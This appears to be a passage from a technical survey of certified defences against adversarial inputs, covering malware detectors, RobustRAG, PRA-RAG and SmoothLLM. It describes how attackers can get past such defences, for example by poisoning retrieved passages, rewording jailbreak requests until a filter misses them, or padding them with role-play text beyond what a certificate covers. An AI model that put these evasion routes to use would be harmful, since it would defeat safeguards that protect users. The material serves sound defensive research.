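Voting also requires most windows of the text to support the right label. That may hold for a spam message or a hostile film review, but if a long message contains a single harmful sentence, nearly all of its windows are harmless and will outvote the few that contain it, even without an attack. Voting is therefore better suited to labels that apply to a long text as a whole, and erase-and-check to short requests.

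### Certified malware detection

The closest tests of these counts come from malware detectors that classify a program from its raw bytes. An attacker can often add bytes to a program without changing what it does, so both replacement and insertion are realistic threats.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, cut each program into chunks of $z$ bytes that don't overlap, and let a classifier vote on every chunk. A run of $p$ altered bytes touches at most

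$$\Delta=\left\lceil\frac pz\right\rceil+1$$

chunks. For replaced bytes they require a lead of $2\Delta$, as in the image method. For inserted bytes they require only $\Delta$, because new chunks add votes without taking any away.

With fixed chunks, unlike overlapping windows, inserting one byte near the start shifts every later byte and so changes all the later chunks. Gibert and colleagues pad each section of the program with zeros until it fills a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion in one section doesn't change the chunks in the others. Ordinary prose has no such sections, but a defender could pad separate e-mails or files in the same way.

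Their margin for insertions can be one vote too small. Suppose four chunks vote 3 to 1 for "malware", and the fourth, which voted "malware", is only partly full. An attacker adds $z$ bytes, which fill the fourth chunk and spill over into a fifth. Both $\Delta$ and the lead are 2, so the rule certifies the program. But if the attacker flips the fourth chunk and wins the fifth, the vote becomes 3 to 2 for "benign". The padding prevents this if the added bytes start in a chunk of their own. Otherwise a lead of $\Delta+1$ would be safe, and requiring it would make little difference for programs with many chunks.

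These are the certified accuracies they report for one detector, MalConv, with 512-byte chunks:

| Size of the attack, as a share of the program | Replacement | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are unavoidable because an attacker who replaces half of the program, or doubles its length by adding content, controls at least half of the votes. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit this by adding a very large amount of content, and adding bytes to a program is easy.

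The chunk-voting detector was slightly less accurate on unaltered programs, classifying 96.1% correctly, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary detector. When the researchers combined several attacks on 500 malicious programs, the ordinary detector caught 33.0% and the chunk-voting detector caught 85.2%. The certified figure was 81.6%, so apart from the possible missing vote, no stronger attack of the same size could have lowered detection much further.

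These results look far better than any for text, probably because programs are long. The study used files of up to a megabyte, or about 2,000 chunks. The classifier also learned to give every chunk the label of its whole program, which apparently works well enough for malware.

### Deleting elements at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives a certificate that also covers scattered changes. The defence makes many copies of the input, deletes each element of each copy with probability $p$, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a vote. The certificate covers any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a limit on the total number of edits.

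The argument for insertions is simple. If an attacker adds $r$ elements, a random copy loses all of them with probability $p^r$. What remains then has the same distribution as a thinned copy of the original. If the classifier labels a share $\mu$ of the original's copies correctly, it therefore labels at least $p^r\mu$ of the attacked copies correctly. With two classes, the right label is sure to win if

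$$p^r\mu>\tfrac12 .$$

The certificate doesn't depend on where the added elements are, so an attacker gains nothing by scattering them. The defence also needs only thousands of classifier runs, compared with $10^{22}$ for erase-and-check. Because it samples the copies, its certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

The drawback is how much text the defence has to delete. Even with a perfect classifier, covering 20 inserted tokens requires a deletion probability $p$ of at least 0.966. That would leave about four randomly chosen tokens of a 120-token prompt, which is rarely enough to tell what somebody is asking for.

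Deletion lowers accuracy much less on programs. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, MalConv still classified 96.5% of programs correctly, compared with 98.9% without the defence. Certified accuracy was 91% against any 128 byte edits. The median certificate covered 137 edits, which is nearly the maximum possible at that deletion rate but only about 0.06% of the file. Raising the rate to 99.9% increased the median to 688 edits and lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

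Gibert and colleagues' chunk voting beat RS-Del in their combined attack, where RS-Del caught 66.0% of the malicious programs. But they write that they deleted each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues used at least 90%. At 3%, the certificate covers no edits, so this wasn't a fair test of RS-Del as a certified defence.

Huang and colleagues point out that changing "likes" to "hates" is a single edit but reverses the meaning of a sentence. A classifier certified against one replaced word would have to give both sentences the same label. Insertions can also change the meaning, as the bank example shows, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed.

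### Voting over retrieved passages

In RAG systems, the retrieved text already arrives in separate passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), two of whom had earlier worked on PatchCleanser, use this separation in RobustRAG, a defence presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The language model answers the question separately from each passage, or small group of passages, and the defence combines the answers. A malicious passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it or its group but can't affect the other answers.

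For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker's passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one, leaving nine honest votes. If those votes split 6 to 3, the attacker can only narrow the result to 6 to 4. A 5 to 4 split has no certificate, because the attacker can force a tie. The attacker controls only one vote because planted text can't extend beyond its own passage. If the system instead took votes from 50-token windows of running text, a single inserted token could shift the lead by 99 votes.

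Free-form answers are harder to vote on because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to handle this. The first extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the question from these keywords alone. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and one passage may be malicious. A keyword in three or more answers from benign passages is always kept, one in fewer than two is never kept, and the attacker decides whether those in exactly two are kept. To certify a question, the defender runs the model with every combination of these undecided keywords and takes the worst result. Four undecided keywords give 16 combinations. Xiang and colleagues count a question as uncertified if it has more than 15 undecided keywords.

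The second way combines the answers while the model writes them. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities for each token. A malicious passage can change the gap between the two leading tokens by at most 1, since no probability exceeds 1. When the gap is too small to be safe, the defence can use the token the model would write without any passages. To certify the answer, the defender follows every continuation the attacker could still force.

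These are their results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of them malicious. The free-form rows use the keyword method.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

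Certified accuracy on RealtimeQA is half as high for short answers as for multiple choice. With only 100 questions in each set, the standard errors are at most five percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. Free-form answers evidently make certification much harder, though the questions are also harder to answer without a list of options.

Existing attacks did less damage to RobustRAG than its guarantee allows for. A prompt injection cut ordinary RAG's accuracy on the short RealtimeQA questions from 61% to 1%, while RobustRAG still answered 64% correctly. An attack designed for RobustRAG might bring its accuracy closer to the certified 34%, or the proof may allow for attacks that no real passage could produce.

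RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also has trouble with questions that require facts from several passages, since the model answers from each one separately. If five of the ten passages are malicious, it can't certify anything. RobustRAG doesn't control how many malicious passages the retriever returns, and Chang and colleagues showed that a short optimised prefix can get a planted text into the top results for most queries. An attacker who plants several such texts may exceed the number RobustRAG can tolerate. The guarantee also covers only the final answer. If an agent can send e-mail while processing a single passage, a malicious passage could trigger an e-mail before the answers are combined.

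### A guarantee about embeddings

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look for a faster way to use several passages safely. Their defence retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 groups of three. It represents each group by a vector and searches for the group whose vector is at the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the vectors. The language model then answers from a weighted average of that group's passages. If one of the eight passages is malicious, a majority of the groups (35 of 56) are still clean. With two malicious passages, only 20 are clean, so the majority argument no longer works.

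This defence did well in tests with existing attacks. With Mistral on Natural Questions, poisoned passages produced the attacker's answer 1% of the time, compared with 9% for RobustRAG's keyword method. Its accuracy was lower, at 62% compared with RobustRAG's 66%, but it took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 27.

The 1% is a measured attack success rate, though, whereas the certificate bounds the angle by which an attacker can move the chosen vector. Under attack, the average bounds ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart are unrelated by this measure, so many of these bounds allow the attacker to replace the content entirely. Even a small bound wouldn't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same.

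The bounds are so wide because the method takes the 50th smallest of the 56 distances from the centre, to allow for the groups that contain the malicious passage, and then triples it. It triples the distance because it finds the smallest ball only approximately.

Proving that most vectors in the ball are clean also doesn't prove that the group at its centre is clean. To show that, Tan and colleagues assume that groups with a malicious passage lie a certain distance from the clean ones. An attacker could try to break this assumption by writing a false passage in the style of the honest ones. PRA-RAG may be a good practical defence, but its certificate is much weaker than RobustRAG's.

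### SmoothLLM and fragile strings

*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a defence for chat models that also comes with a formula for its success. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If more than half of the replies are jailbroken, the defence counts as broken. If each copy resists the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the defence holds is

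$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, this is 99.4%. But voting magnifies weakness as well as strength, and with $\alpha=0.4$ it is only 37%.

The certificate therefore depends on $\alpha$. Deriving $\alpha$ requires assuming that the adversarial string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once $k$ or more of the string's characters change. The value of $\alpha$ then follows from the chance that a random copy has at least $k$ changes in the string.

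*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption is too strict because some altered copies still succeed. Its replacement allows a share $\varepsilon$ of them to succeed. Suppose 90% of copies have enough changes. Under the original assumption, $\alpha$ is at least 0.9, and a defense with ten copies holds with a probability of 99.98%. If a fifth of that 90% still succeed, $\alpha$ may be only $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, and the probability falls to 96.6%.

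The new assumption is more realistic, but both assumptions describe the attack rather than the defence. A defender can estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ for known GCG strings, but the values may be quite different for the next attack. An attacker can also try to change them by optimising a string's average success over random character changes, as EOT does for random rotations. A jailbreak in ordinary sentences may survive many misspellings without this optimisation. The formula is correct for fragile strings, but it isn't a certificate in the sense used for patches.

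### When the attacker writes the whole request

A patch certificate protects a picture that the attacker didn't choose. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign has to start from that sign. But a jailbreaker writes the entire message and can discard any request that the filter detects.

This makes erase-and-check's 92% less reassuring than the same figure would be for images. The figure is an average over a fixed list of requests, but an attacker can reword a request until the filter misses it, without adding an adversarial string. The certificate doesn't cover the new wording, because it applies only to requests that the filter catches when nothing has been added. Rewording is a more serious threat than adversarial strings, because Nasr and colleagues' most successful attacks used ordinary language.

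The attacker can also add more text than the certificate covers. A role-play story around a request may run to hundreds of tokens. A defender could respond by checking every continuous piece of the prompt, which would cover any amount of text added before and after the original request. A 400-token prompt would need 80,200 checks, which is feasible with a small filter. But this defense would also reject any honest message that quotes a harmful request, such as a question from a teacher who found one in a pupil's essay.

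Prompt injection is closer to a patch attack, because the user's question and the benign passages are fixed and the attacker controls only a limited part of the model's input. RobustRAG's guarantee therefore holds however a malicious passage is worded, even if it is fluent and persuasive, as long as enough benign passages support the right answer.
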